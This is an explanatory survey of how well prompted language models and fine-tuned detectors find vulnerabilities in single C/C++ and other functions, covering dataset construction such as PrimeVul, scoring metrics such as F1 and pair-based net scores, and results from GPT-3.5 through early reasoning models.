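# Function-level vulnerability detection from GPT-3.5 to reasoning models, compared with fine-tuned detectors

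## The task, the scores and the two kinds of detector

Function-level vulnerability detection means deciding, from the source code of a single function, whether that function contains a security vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to crash a program, read its data or take control of it. A function is a named block of code, and a large program has many thousands of them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *VulnLLM-R* that most machine-learning work on vulnerabilities, and most of the benchmarks for it, is done at this level. For years the detectors were small neural networks that researchers trained on labelled functions. General-purpose language models, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now be used for the same task without that training, and each new generation raises again the question of whether the purpose-built detectors are still better.

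A detector might receive, for example, a C function that copies a name from another part of the program into a 64-byte buffer.

```c
int set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char buf[64];

    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    buf[len] = '\0';
    return save_name(u, buf);
}
```

Nothing here stops `len` from being 5,000. In that case `memcpy` writes past the end of `buf` and over whatever the program keeps next to it in memory, and an attacker who controls those bytes can sometimes control what the program does next. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types, lists the error as CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. The repair is a bounds check just before the copy:

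```c
    if (len >= sizeof(buf))
        return -1;
```

The repaired function rejects any name longer than 63 bytes, which leaves room for the zero that ends the string. If the check used `>` instead of `>=`, the function would still accept a 64-byte name and write that zero one byte past the end of the buffer, so a correct repair and a faulty one can differ by a single character. A detector receives one version of the function and has to answer "vulnerable" or "benign".

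Real fixes are often about this small. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, built the VulSpot dataset from public vulnerability records and found that the fixes in its C and C++ functions touch a median of two statements. For 29.3% of the functions with an out-of-bounds write, the fix only inserts code, as it does in `set_name`. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, give a similar example from real code. A function in the SerenityOS operating system reads ZIP archives without checking the length of the file name or of an extra field, and the fix adds the two checks.

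### Where the labels come from

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would cost too much, so dataset builders derive labels from the history of open-source projects. A publicly reported vulnerability gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and its public entry often links to the commit, or recorded code change, that fixed it. The builders collect every function that the commit changed, and label the version before the commit vulnerable and the version after it benign. They usually also include the unchanged functions from the same files and label them benign. These unchanged functions outnumber all the others. In VulSpot, for example, only 5.6% of functions are vulnerable.

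The recipe's weak point is its assumption that a security commit changes only vulnerable code. If the maintainers had fixed `set_name` by adding a parameter for the buffer size, every function that calls it would have changed in the same commit, and the recipe would label all those callers vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) describes this case, and *VulValidate* (2026) aims to catch such wrong labels by running the code.

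PrimeVul, the dataset that most of the later comparisons use in some form, has stricter labelling rules. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) label a function vulnerable if it is the only one that the security commit changed. They also label it vulnerable if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions in C and C++. They split it by date, using the oldest 80% of functions for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. With a random split, a detector could be trained on newer code than it is tested on, or trained on the repaired `set_name` and tested on the broken one.

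The same history can be used for a harder, paired test, in which the model gets a function from before and after a fix and has to flag the first version as vulnerable and the second as safe. It sees the versions one at a time and isn't told that they are a pair. For PrimeVul's paired test, Ding and colleagues kept only pairs whose versions share at least 80% of their text, so that length, naming style and subject matter would be little help in telling them apart.

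### Trained detectors and prompted models

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of code. The usual choices are small models: the 60-million-parameter version of CodeT5, and CodeBERT and UniXcoder, which have 125 million parameters each. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Researchers add a classification head, a final layer that starts from random values, and adjust all the parameters together until the output agrees with the labels on the training functions.

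A fine-tuned detector estimates the probability that a function is vulnerable and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Researchers can set the threshold to whatever value gives the best score on the tuning data. The detector gives no reasons for its estimate. Bian and colleagues note that CodeBERT and similar models read only the first 510 tokens (words or fragments of words) of a function. If a flaw and its repair both come after that point, these models receive the same input for the vulnerable and repaired versions.

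A prompted model has had no training on the task. Researchers paste the function into a written request and read the reply. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses a typical request, which asks for a first line consisting of the word "Verdict" and either "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", followed by a brief justification. A program then extracts that line. Some researchers add a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or tell the model to work through the code step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). A prompted model normally has no threshold to adjust. How readily it flags a function as vulnerable depends on its general training and the wording of the request, and nobody has tuned this to suit the test.

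Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long analysis before they answer, whether or not the request asks for one. Nie and colleagues describe two ways to produce them. A developer can fine-tune a model on analyses written by an existing reasoning model, or use reinforcement learning, which lets the model attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. A good analysis of `set_name` would ask where `len` comes from, notice that no line limits it, and follow an oversized value into `memcpy`. *Beyond True or False* (2026) classifies DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 as standard models, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning models. The distinction has since become less clear, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) calls that model a "hybrid".

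A specialised reasoning model combines the two approaches. It is a small language model further trained to write an analysis of code for vulnerabilities before giving a verdict. Nie and colleagues trained a general seven-billion-parameter model on analyses by two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, discarding those that ended in a wrong answer. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, started with a four-billion-parameter model and added reinforcement learning after imitation training.

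The probe is another hybrid. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) run each function through a general-purpose large language model but don't prompt it for a verdict. A small classifier, which they trained on labelled functions, converts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the function) into a risk score. The detector as a whole is therefore trained on the task, although the language model is not fine-tuned.

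### Scores for single functions

A set of 1,000 functions with the same proportion of vulnerable functions as VulSpot would contain 56 vulnerable functions and 944 benign ones. A hypothetical detector flags 40 of the vulnerable functions and 94 of the benign ones. It has 40 true positives (TP), 16 false negatives (FN), 94 false positives (FP) and 850 true negatives (TN). All the common scores are calculated from these four counts.

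| Score | What it measures | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 0.89 |
| Precision | share of alarms that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.30 |
| Recall | share of vulnerable functions flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.71 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.42 |
| False positive rate | share of benign functions flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 |
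| Flag rate | share of all functions flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 0.13 |

Accuracy is close to useless on data like these, because a program that labels every function safe scores 0.944 and beats the imaginary detector, although it finds nothing. Its F1 is zero, which is the main reason researchers prefer F1. But F1 also depends on the share of functions in the test that are vulnerable. If that share were half, the imaginary detector's precision would rise from 0.30 to 0.88 and its F1 from 0.42 to 0.79, even with the same recall and false positive rate.

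Ding and colleagues also have a practical objection to F1. Almost all real code is benign, so a tool with a respectable F1 score can still overwhelm its users with false alarms. Their alternative, the Vulnerability Detection Score, is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when its threshold is set to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.5%, so lower is better. It suits fine-tuned detectors, which have an adjustable threshold, but a prompted model that answers only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" has no threshold to adjust.

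### Scores for pairs

A paired test has four possible outcomes per pair, and Ding and colleagues introduced the abbreviations now in general use for them. The model may flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one (P-C), flag both (P-V), clear both (P-B), or clear the vulnerable version and flag the fixed one (P-R). The pair-correct rate is the share of P-C pairs, and the reversed rate is the share of P-R pairs.

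A model can get some pairs right by chance. The baseline for this is a model that ignores the code and flags each function independently with the same probability p. It flags both versions of a pair with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It gets the pair right if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, which has probability p(1 − p). The reverse outcome, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one, has the same probability.

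The n pairs contain n vulnerable and n fixed functions, so on average the model produces np true positives, np false positives and n(1 − p) false negatives. Its F1 is therefore 2np / (2np + np + n(1 − p)), which simplifies to 2p / (1 + 2p). The next table gives this F1 for a model that flags 80% of functions and for one that flags 20%.

| | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Reference model | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 |
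|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct (P-C) | flagged | cleared | p(1 − p) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Both flagged (P-V) | flagged | flagged | p² | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Both cleared (P-B) | cleared | cleared | (1 − p)² | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Reversed (P-R) | cleared | flagged | p(1 − p) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| F1 | | | 2p / (1 + 2p) | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Neither model uses any information about the code, so pair-correct rightly gives them the same score. The F1 of one is more than twice that of the other only because it flags functions more often. A model that flags everything has an even higher F1, 0.67, but gets no pairs correct. Cichoń and Dmitruk, who set out this reference model, then measured how closely F1 follows the flag rate in real systems.

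Pair-correct can also be misleading. The reference model's highest score is 0.25, at p = 0.5, which is equivalent to tossing a coin for each function. A real model might score lower, getting 15% of pairs right, reversing 2% and giving both versions the same answer in the other 83%. But the coin toss reverses as many pairs as it gets right, while this model is right in about 88% of the pairs where it gives the two versions different answers.

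Cichoń and Dmitruk's net score corrects for this by subtracting the reversed rate from the pair-correct rate. The imagined model scores 0.13 and the coin scores zero. The reference model also scores zero at every p, as does a model that always gives both versions the same answer.

If the model gives a verdict on every function in a paired test, the net score equals recall minus the false positive rate, and accuracy equals (1 + net score) / 2. Recall is the share of pairs in which the model flags the vulnerable version, P-C + P-V. The false positive rate is the share in which it flags the fixed version, P-V + P-R. Subtracting the second from the first cancels P-V and leaves the net score, P-C − P-R. An accuracy of 55% on a paired test is therefore a net score of 0.10.

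Li and colleagues draw eight answers for each version of a function and report two pair scores. Pairwise Pass@1 is the pair-correct rate averaged over the eight attempts, and Pairwise Pass@8 is the share of pairs judged correctly in at least one attempt. For detectors that produce a probability, Bian and colleagues use PairRank, the percentage of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher probability, with ties counting half. Chance is 50%. PairRank is easier to satisfy than pair-correct, because a detector that rates the broken `set_name` at 0.09 and the repaired one at 0.08 ranks the pair correctly but flags neither version as vulnerable.

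### What it would mean for the gap to close

Asking whether general models have caught up with trained detectors combines three questions, and a paper can answer one without addressing the others.

Whether prompted models have closed the gap with fine-tuned detectors depends partly on the score used. Suppose a fine-tuned detector behaves like the reference model, flagging functions at random, with p = 0.2, and a newer prompted model does the same with p = 0.8. The prompted model has a much higher F1, but the two tie on pair-correct and both have a net score of zero. The example is artificial, but such a difference in flag rates is plausible. In PrimeVul's training data, about one function in 33 is vulnerable, so a detector trained on such data learns to give low probabilities, whereas a prompted model has not been fitted to that rate.

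The comparison also depends on which trained detector the general model has to beat. CodeBERT dates from 2020, so outscoring it is a fairly easy test for a general model of 2026, which may still lose to a specialised reasoning model or to a probe. Newer trained detectors also build on general models. Nie and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter specialist on written analyses from DeepSeek-R1, and Lbath and Amini's probe reads the activations of language models released years after CodeBERT. Better general models can therefore lead to better trained detectors too.

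An F1 score from a test with 5% vulnerable functions is a poor guide to the score on a balanced test, as the jump from 0.42 to 0.79 showed. Both kinds of detector can also have advantages that the score doesn't show. A fine-tuned detector has usually trained on functions labeled by the same method as the test functions, with the same quirks. A recent general model may have trained on the test functions, their fixes and public discussion of them, since nearly all of this code is open source. Ouchebara and Dupont add new vulnerabilities to VulSpot every month partly for that reason.

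### The generations of models

The general models in these comparisons span about four years. Dates without a day are approximate and refer to when the model was released or, for the latest open models, when it was tested.

- 2022–2023: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from OpenAI, the two large models that Ding and colleagues prompted.
- 2024: GPT-4o, also from OpenAI. Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, both prompted and fine-tuned it, on code in seven programming languages.
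- First half of 2025: the early reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1 from China, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the same period.
- Second half of 2025: DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) dates to December 11.
- First half of 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5), Opus 4.7 (April 16) and Opus 4.8 (May 28). *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tests Opus 4.7 beside GPT-5.4, Codex 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; Cichoń and Dmitruk test Opus 4.8 beside Grok 4.3.
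- Autumn 2026: GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, three models with openly available weights, which Lbath and Amini needed because a probe cannot read the activations of a model behind a commercial interface.

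## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against fine-tuned detectors on PrimeVul, 2024

In early tests on this task, ChatGPT did far worse than existing fine-tuned detectors. *ChatGPT for Vulnerability Detection, Classification, and Repair* (Fu et al., 2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with functions from BigVul, then a standard test set of about 188,000 C and C++ functions. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 10% and GPT-4 reached 29%, while AIBugHunter, a fine-tuned detector with 120 million parameters, reached 94%. *Pros and Cons! Evaluating ChatGPT on Software Vulnerability* (Yin, 2024) made a similar comparison on 13,425 BigVul functions, 724 of them vulnerable. GPT-3.5 again scored about 10%, and the fine-tuned detector LineVul scored 26%.

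The gap between 94% and 26% is surprising, because AIBugHunter builds on LineVul and both papers used BigVul. Most of it presumably comes from differences in how the researchers prepared the data and trained the detectors, so F1 on BigVul is a poor measure of a trained detector. The ranking of the models was not entirely settled either. In *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), GPT-3.5 with the best prompt beat a fine-tuned CodeBERT by 4.0% on accuracy but lost to it by 15.3% on F1. GPT-4 beat CodeBERT by 34.8% on accuracy, but it was run on only half of the test set because of its cost.

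### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues first merged four existing datasets: BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They excluded Devign, another popular dataset, because many of its commits were unrelated to security.

The PrimeVul pipeline then removed duplicates. It stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that is identical for identical text. If a function had the same hash before and after the commit, only its formatting had changed, and the pipeline discarded it. It also discarded any function whose hash was already in the collection. In the older datasets BigVul and CVEfixes, 12.7% and 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions, respectively, also appeared in the training set, so a detector could label them correctly from memory.

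Ding and colleagues then applied their two labelling rules and dropped commits in which no function met either. To check the labels, three of them read 50 functions labelled under each rule, along with the commit messages, vulnerability reports and developers' discussions. They judged the labels correct for 86% of the functions that were the only one changed in their commit, and for 92% of those identified through the National Vulnerability Database. They cite a label accuracy of 25% for BigVul.

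The final dataset draws on 755 projects. The split by date also keeps all functions from one commit in the same set, because developers often fix several copies of a flaw at once. The test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, so about one in 37 is vulnerable. It includes 564 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Some vulnerable functions are unpaired because the fix deleted them or rewrote too much of their code.

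### The fall from BigVul to PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five code models, training each one separately on BigVul and on PrimeVul. CodeT5, CodeBERT and UniXcoder are commonly used small models, while StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 have seven billion parameters each.

| F1 (%) | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
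| CodeT5 | 64.93 | 5.82 | 19.70 |
| CodeBERT | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30 | 1.91 | 19.61 |

StarCoder2 had the best F1 on BigVul, 68.26%, but fell to 3.09% on PrimeVul. Its accuracy and F1 on PrimeVul imply that it found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raised about 70 false alarms. After training on PrimeVul, it found about 85 and raised about 160 false alarms.

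Part of the fall in F1 comes from the lower share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test set, 2.7% compared with 5.8% in BigVul. On BigVul, StarCoder2 flagged roughly 71% of vulnerable functions and 2.2% of benign ones. The same two rates on PrimeVul would give an F1 of about 56%, so the lower share accounts for some 12 points of StarCoder2's 65-point fall. The rest must come from the removal of duplicates, the stricter labels and the newer test code. Ding and colleagues changed all of these together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

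The results on pairs are similar. CodeGen2.5, trained and tested on BigVul, got 40.8% of pairs right and reversed the labels on 3.5%, a net score of 37 points. Trained and tested on PrimeVul, it got 3.0% right and reversed 2.0%. CodeGen2.5 probably benefited from BigVul's random split, whereas PrimeVul splits its data by date.

An F1 near 20% is very low for practical use, though well above chance on this test, where flagging every function would score 5.2%. When Ding and colleagues set the thresholds so that the five detectors trained on PrimeVul flagged at most 0.5% of benign functions, the detectors missed between 89% and 92% of the vulnerable ones.

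Ding and colleagues also tried to improve how UniXcoder was trained. When they weighted errors on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily as errors on benign ones, the model still missed around 90% of vulnerabilities. A contrastive method, which pushes the model's internal representations of vulnerable and benign functions apart, raised F1 from 21.43% to 24.46% and pair-correct from 1.60% to 2.30%. It also cut the reversed rate from 1.24% to 0.35%. The gain is marginal, as they say, with 13 correct pairs and two reversed ones out of 564.

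### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the pairs

Ding and colleagues tested the two OpenAI models with a two-shot prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. In the two-shot prompt, they told the model it was a security expert, showed it one benign and one vulnerable function with the correct answers, and asked for only a yes or no on a new function. Their code repository, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), lists the models as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0125-preview, with output limited to 1,024 tokens and a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token.

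The PrimeVul study also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so its trained detectors include a large general model. To save money, the study used a single pass over all the vulnerable training functions and three times as many benign ones. OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning for GPT-4.

The table gives the four outcomes that Ding and colleagues report for each model, as percentages of the 564 pairs. The net scores, their 95% intervals and the flag rates are calculated from those outcomes.

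| | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score (95% interval) | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 1.06 | 12.94 | 84.75 | 1.24 | −0.2 (−1.4 to 1.1) | 14 |
| CodeBERT | 1.77 | 11.35 | 86.17 | 0.71 | 1.1 (−0.2 to 2.4) | 13 |
| UniXcoder | 1.60 | 12.06 | 85.11 | 1.24 | 0.4 (−1.0 to 1.7) | 13 |
| StarCoder2 | 2.30 | 8.16 | 88.30 | 1.24 | 1.1 (−0.5 to 2.6) | 10 |
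| CodeGen2.5 | 3.01 | 10.82 | 84.22 | 1.95 | 1.1 (−0.8 to 2.9) | 13 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24 | 5.32 | 90.96 | 2.48 | −1.2 (−2.8 to 0.3) | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, two-shot | 5.67 | 13.83 | 77.84 | 2.66 | 3.0 (0.6 to 5.4) | 18 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 0.7 (−2.1 to 3.5) | 11 |
| GPT-4, two-shot | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 3.4 (1.2 to 5.5) | 75 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 4.6 (0.8 to 8.4) | 65 |
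| Random guessing | 22.70 | 26.24 | 26.42 | 24.65 | −2.0 (−7.6 to 3.7) | 50 |

Every prompted model beat every fine-tuned one on pair-correct. The lowest prompted result was 5.14%, and the highest fine-tuned result was 3.01%. GPT-4 with chain of thought did best at 12.94%, which is within the 7% to 18% range that Cichoń and Dmitruk measured in 2026 for seven newer models on 200 PrimeVul pairs.

Chain of thought raised GPT-4's net score only from 3.4 to 4.6 points, because it increased reversed pairs as well as correct ones. Correct pairs rose from 29 to 73, and reversed pairs from 10 to 47. GPT-4 gave the two versions of a function different answers about three times as often as before, but it was right in 61% of those cases, down from 74%. GPT-3.5 gained three correct pairs and 16 reversed ones, so its net score fell.

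Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-3.5 with either prompt. It labeled both versions of the function benign in 91% of pairs, and it swapped the labels in twice as many pairs as it got right. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which had three benign functions for every vulnerable one. That is plausible, because a model that has learned little beyond this ratio will nearly always give "benign" the higher probability, and at temperature zero it always outputs the more probable answer.

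Small models can also give both versions of a function the same label, whether vulnerable or benign. *VulTriage* (2026) reports that a CodeBERT trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions flagged all 870 functions in a later version of the paired test as vulnerable. A CodeT5 trained on the full, mostly benign data labeled both versions benign in 373 of 435 pairs. Neither model labeled both versions correctly in any pair, although CodeBERT's F1 score was 67% and CodeT5's was 21%.

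F1 on the pairs would also have exaggerated GPT-4's lead over UniXcoder in 2024. Calculated from the outcomes in the table, F1 is 58% for GPT-4 with chain of thought and 22% for UniXcoder. Flagging functions at random, at the same rates as these models, would have scored 56% and 21%.

### How firm the lead is

Net scores of a few points, on 564 pairs, need an error estimate. With c correct and r reversed pairs out of n, the net score is (c − r) / n and its standard error is

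√(c + r − (c − r)² / n) / n.

For GPT-4 with chain of thought, c is 73 and r is 47. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the 95% interval around 4.6 runs from about 0.8 to 8.4 points. By this measure, three of the four prompted set-ups differ detectably from a model whose answers don't depend on whether the function has been fixed, but none of the fine-tuned detectors does.

The difference between the GPT models and the fine-tuned detectors is less certain. GPT-4 with chain of thought is 3.5 points ahead of CodeBERT, with a margin of error of about 4.0 points if their errors are independent. Both models judged the same pairs, so the actual margin of error depends on which pairs each got right.

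All these intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the pairs as independent. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) could trace 414 of the pairs in a later release of the test back to their source code, and 43% of those came from TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. Functions from the same project resemble each other, so a model that misclassifies one Vim function may misclassify several. If this halved the effective number of pairs, GPT-4's interval would widen to include zero.

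A second paired test from the same spring gives similar numbers. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used 386 pairs from SVEN, a small dataset with hand-checked labels. GPT-4 judged both versions correctly in 18.9% of pairs and both wrongly in 13.7%, a net score of 5.2 points. GPT-3.5 judged both correctly in 11.3% and both wrongly in 7.8%, a net score of 3.5 points. With so few pairs, the intervals again include zero, but the similar PrimeVul results make a small positive score more believable.

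Steenhoek and colleagues also read 300 responses from the 14 models they tested to see where the reasoning failed. Of the 159 explanations that dealt with a bounds or null check, 80 got it wrong. In one case, GPT-4 identified a check that limits two numbers but still flagged their product as a possible overflow, although even the largest values the check allows would not overflow. Since many security fixes consist of adding such a check, a model that gets half of them wrong will often classify the fixed version the same way as the vulnerable one.

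On pairs, the prompted models of 2024 already outperformed the fine-tuned detectors, clearly on pair-correct and probably on the net score. Performance was still very low, and GPT-4's best result was only 26 more correct pairs than reversed ones.

### Why a coin gets more pairs right

Ding and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which got 22.70% of pairs right in their run (the expected value is 25%). GPT-4's best score is little more than half of that, and they conclude that it could not even outperform guessing. This is true for pair-correct, but it does not show that GPT-4 is worse than chance at telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

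Random guessing gets more pairs right than GPT-4 only because it gives the two versions of a function different answers more often. GPT-4 gave both versions the same answer in 444 of the 564 pairs, and none of those can count as correct. It was right in 73 (61%) of the other 120 pairs. Random guessing gave different answers in 267 pairs and was right in 128 (48%) of them.

If someone kept GPT-4's answers for the 120 pairs and tossed coins for the other 444, about 111 of the tossed pairs would come out correct and another 111 reversed. Pair-correct would rise from 13% to about 33%, above the 25% expected from coin tosses alone, although the tosses add no information about the code. The net score would stay at 4.6 points on average.

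### The full test set

Ding and colleagues ran the GPT models only on the pairs, because the full test set of almost 26,000 functions would have cost too much. The study therefore has no GPT score to compare with the F1 of about 20% that the fine-tuned detectors reached on realistic proportions of vulnerable and benign code.

The paired results allow a rough guess at GPT-4's F1 on the full set. With chain of thought, GPT-4 flagged 67% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of their fixed versions. If it had flagged ordinary benign functions as often as fixed ones, its F1 would have been between 5% and 6%, hardly better than flagging every function. To reach 20%, it could have flagged at most about 14% of the benign functions.

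It may have come closer to that than the pairs suggest, since recently repaired functions are unusually hard to recognize as benign. UniXcoder flagged 13% of the fixed versions but only about 0.9% of all benign functions in the full set. It is unknown whether GPT-4 made a similar distinction, and the fine-tuned detectors could well have been ahead on this test.

UniXcoder flagged 14% of the vulnerable functions and 13% of the fixed versions, so the repair made almost no difference to its predictions. It had learned to recognize the kind of function that ends up in a security commit, which helps when most functions are unlike those. This is how a detector can have an F1 above 20% and a net score near zero. Bian and colleagues found that four small fine-tuned models more often than not gave the fixed version a higher probability of being vulnerable than the original.

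### Why later papers use 435 pairs

Later work on PrimeVul usually reports results on 435 test pairs because the dataset shrank. On 5 September 2024, DLVulDet published version 0.1, which adds the text of the vulnerability report, a link to the commit and the surrounding source file. Some of the older datasets lacked the details needed to recover this information, so the new version keeps only the vulnerabilities for which the team could find it. The original release remains available.

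According to *VulTriage*, the paired data now has 3,789 pairs for training (down from 4,354), 480 for tuning (down from 562) and 435 for testing (down from 564). *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which names version 0.1 as its source, could link 433 test pairs through their commits. The full dataset is also smaller. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) counts 224,533 functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable.

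The test thus lost 129 pairs, almost a quarter of the total. These came from the less well documented vulnerabilities, so they were not a random sample. A score on the remaining 435 pairs is not strictly comparable with GPT-4's 12.94%. GPT-4's score on the smaller test would be 16.8% if it kept all 73 pairs that GPT-4 got right, but could be well below 12.94% if many of them were removed. Differences of two or three points between a 2024 result and a later one may come from the change of release alone.

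## The first reasoning models against fine-tuned detectors, 2025

DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models became widely available in early 2025. There was reason to expect them to detect vulnerabilities better than GPT-4, which had often misread bounds and null checks, because working through the code at length before answering might reduce such errors. Shu and colleagues gave the same test to two reasoning models, a set of fine-tuned detectors, and both untuned and tuned versions of GPT-4o. The reasoning models scored only slightly above chance. However, other researchers measured large gains on textbook flaws in the same year.

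### A test in seven languages

The functions come from REEF, a collection of 4,466 CVEs with fixes in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. Shu and colleagues labelled the version of each function before the security commit as vulnerable and the version after it as benign. They did not apply stricter labelling rules like PrimeVul's. They removed comments, which can reveal the flaw, and excluded functions with a length above 512, the limit for many small models.

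This left 20,165 functions, almost exactly half of them vulnerable, split into 16,126 for training, 2,013 for tuning and 2,026 for testing. Nearly every benign function is the repaired version of a vulnerable one, so the test measures much the same thing as a paired test. Accuracy is a fair score because a model that gives the same answer before and after a fix gets about 50%, however often it flags functions as vulnerable. On a test set of this size, the margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 points.

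Five of the trained detectors are small code models, which Shu and colleagues fine-tuned in full. They include CodeT5P, a successor to CodeT5, and LineVul, which builds on CodeBERT. The other three trained detectors use OpenAI embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers. The parameters of these models are not public, so Shu and colleagues trained only a classifier that takes those numbers as input.

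| Trained detectors (%) | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Embedding-Ada-002 | 50.3 | 100 | 100 | 66.9 |
| Text-Embedding-3-Small | 50.4 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 66.3 |
| Text-Embedding-3-Large | 50.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 66.4 |
| CodeBERT | 51.7 | 100 | 97.1 | 67.6 |
| LineVul | 51.7 | 100 | 97.1 | 67.6 |
| UniXcoder | 58.1 | 89.3 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| CodeT5 | 58.5 | 93.4 | 76.8 | 69.4 |
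| CodeT5P | 60.4 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Flagging everything | 50.3 | 100 | 100 | 66.9 |

Five of the eight detectors flag nearly every function. CodeT5P does best, but it flags three quarters of the repaired functions, and its F1 is only four points above that of a program that flags everything.

CodeT5P's recall exceeds its false positive rate by 20 points, whereas the gap was about one point for the small detectors on PrimeVul's pairs. Much of this difference comes from the choice of languages. CodeT5P's accuracy was 70.6% in JavaScript, about 60% in Java, Go and C#, and 56.2% in Python, but only 52.5% in C++ and 50.8% in C. Small detectors in both studies could thus hardly tell a flaw from its fix in C and C++, the languages of PrimeVul.

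### A newer model or a trained one

Shu and colleagues tested five language models in four ways. In the first, they named the programming language and asked the model to reply with only a 1 (vulnerable) or a 0 (not vulnerable). In the second, they added three solved examples from the training set, using a search method called BM25 to find ones similar to the function being tested. The other two used the same requests after instruction tuning, which further trained the model on all 16,126 training functions, each presented as a request with its correct answer. This tuning makes GPT-4o a trained detector too, though a far larger one.

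The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets. GRACE is a prompting method that adds information about the code's structure to the request.

| Accuracy (F1), % | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 50.1 (27) | 38.7 (47) | 50.4 (38) | 49.1 (49) |
| Code Llama 7B | 48.8 (64) | 47.6 (55) | 47.8 (50) | 50.9 (57) |
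| Llama 3 8B | 50.1 (50) | 43.0 (48) | 51.9 (53) | 49.5 (49) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.3 (55) | 36.2 (41) | 54.5 (53) | 50.0 (48) |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 (42) | 50.4 (47) | 58.7 (53) | 72.0 (71) |
| GRACE | 50.6 (25) | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 (58) | | | |
| QwQ-plus | 53.5 (51) | | | |

The first column lists scores for prompted models in the strict sense, and the non-reasoning ones all perform at chance. Their F1 scores still range from 25% to 64% because GRACE flagged about 16% of the functions as vulnerable, while Code Llama flagged 93%.

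Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o without fine-tuning adds 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning adds 6.3 points to GPT-3.5 and 8.9 to GPT-4o. The same fine-tuning seems to help the newer model somewhat more, but fine-tuning matters more than the model's generation. Size alone doesn't help either. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Code Llama scored between 49% and 51% without examples in the prompt, whether or not they were fine-tuned.

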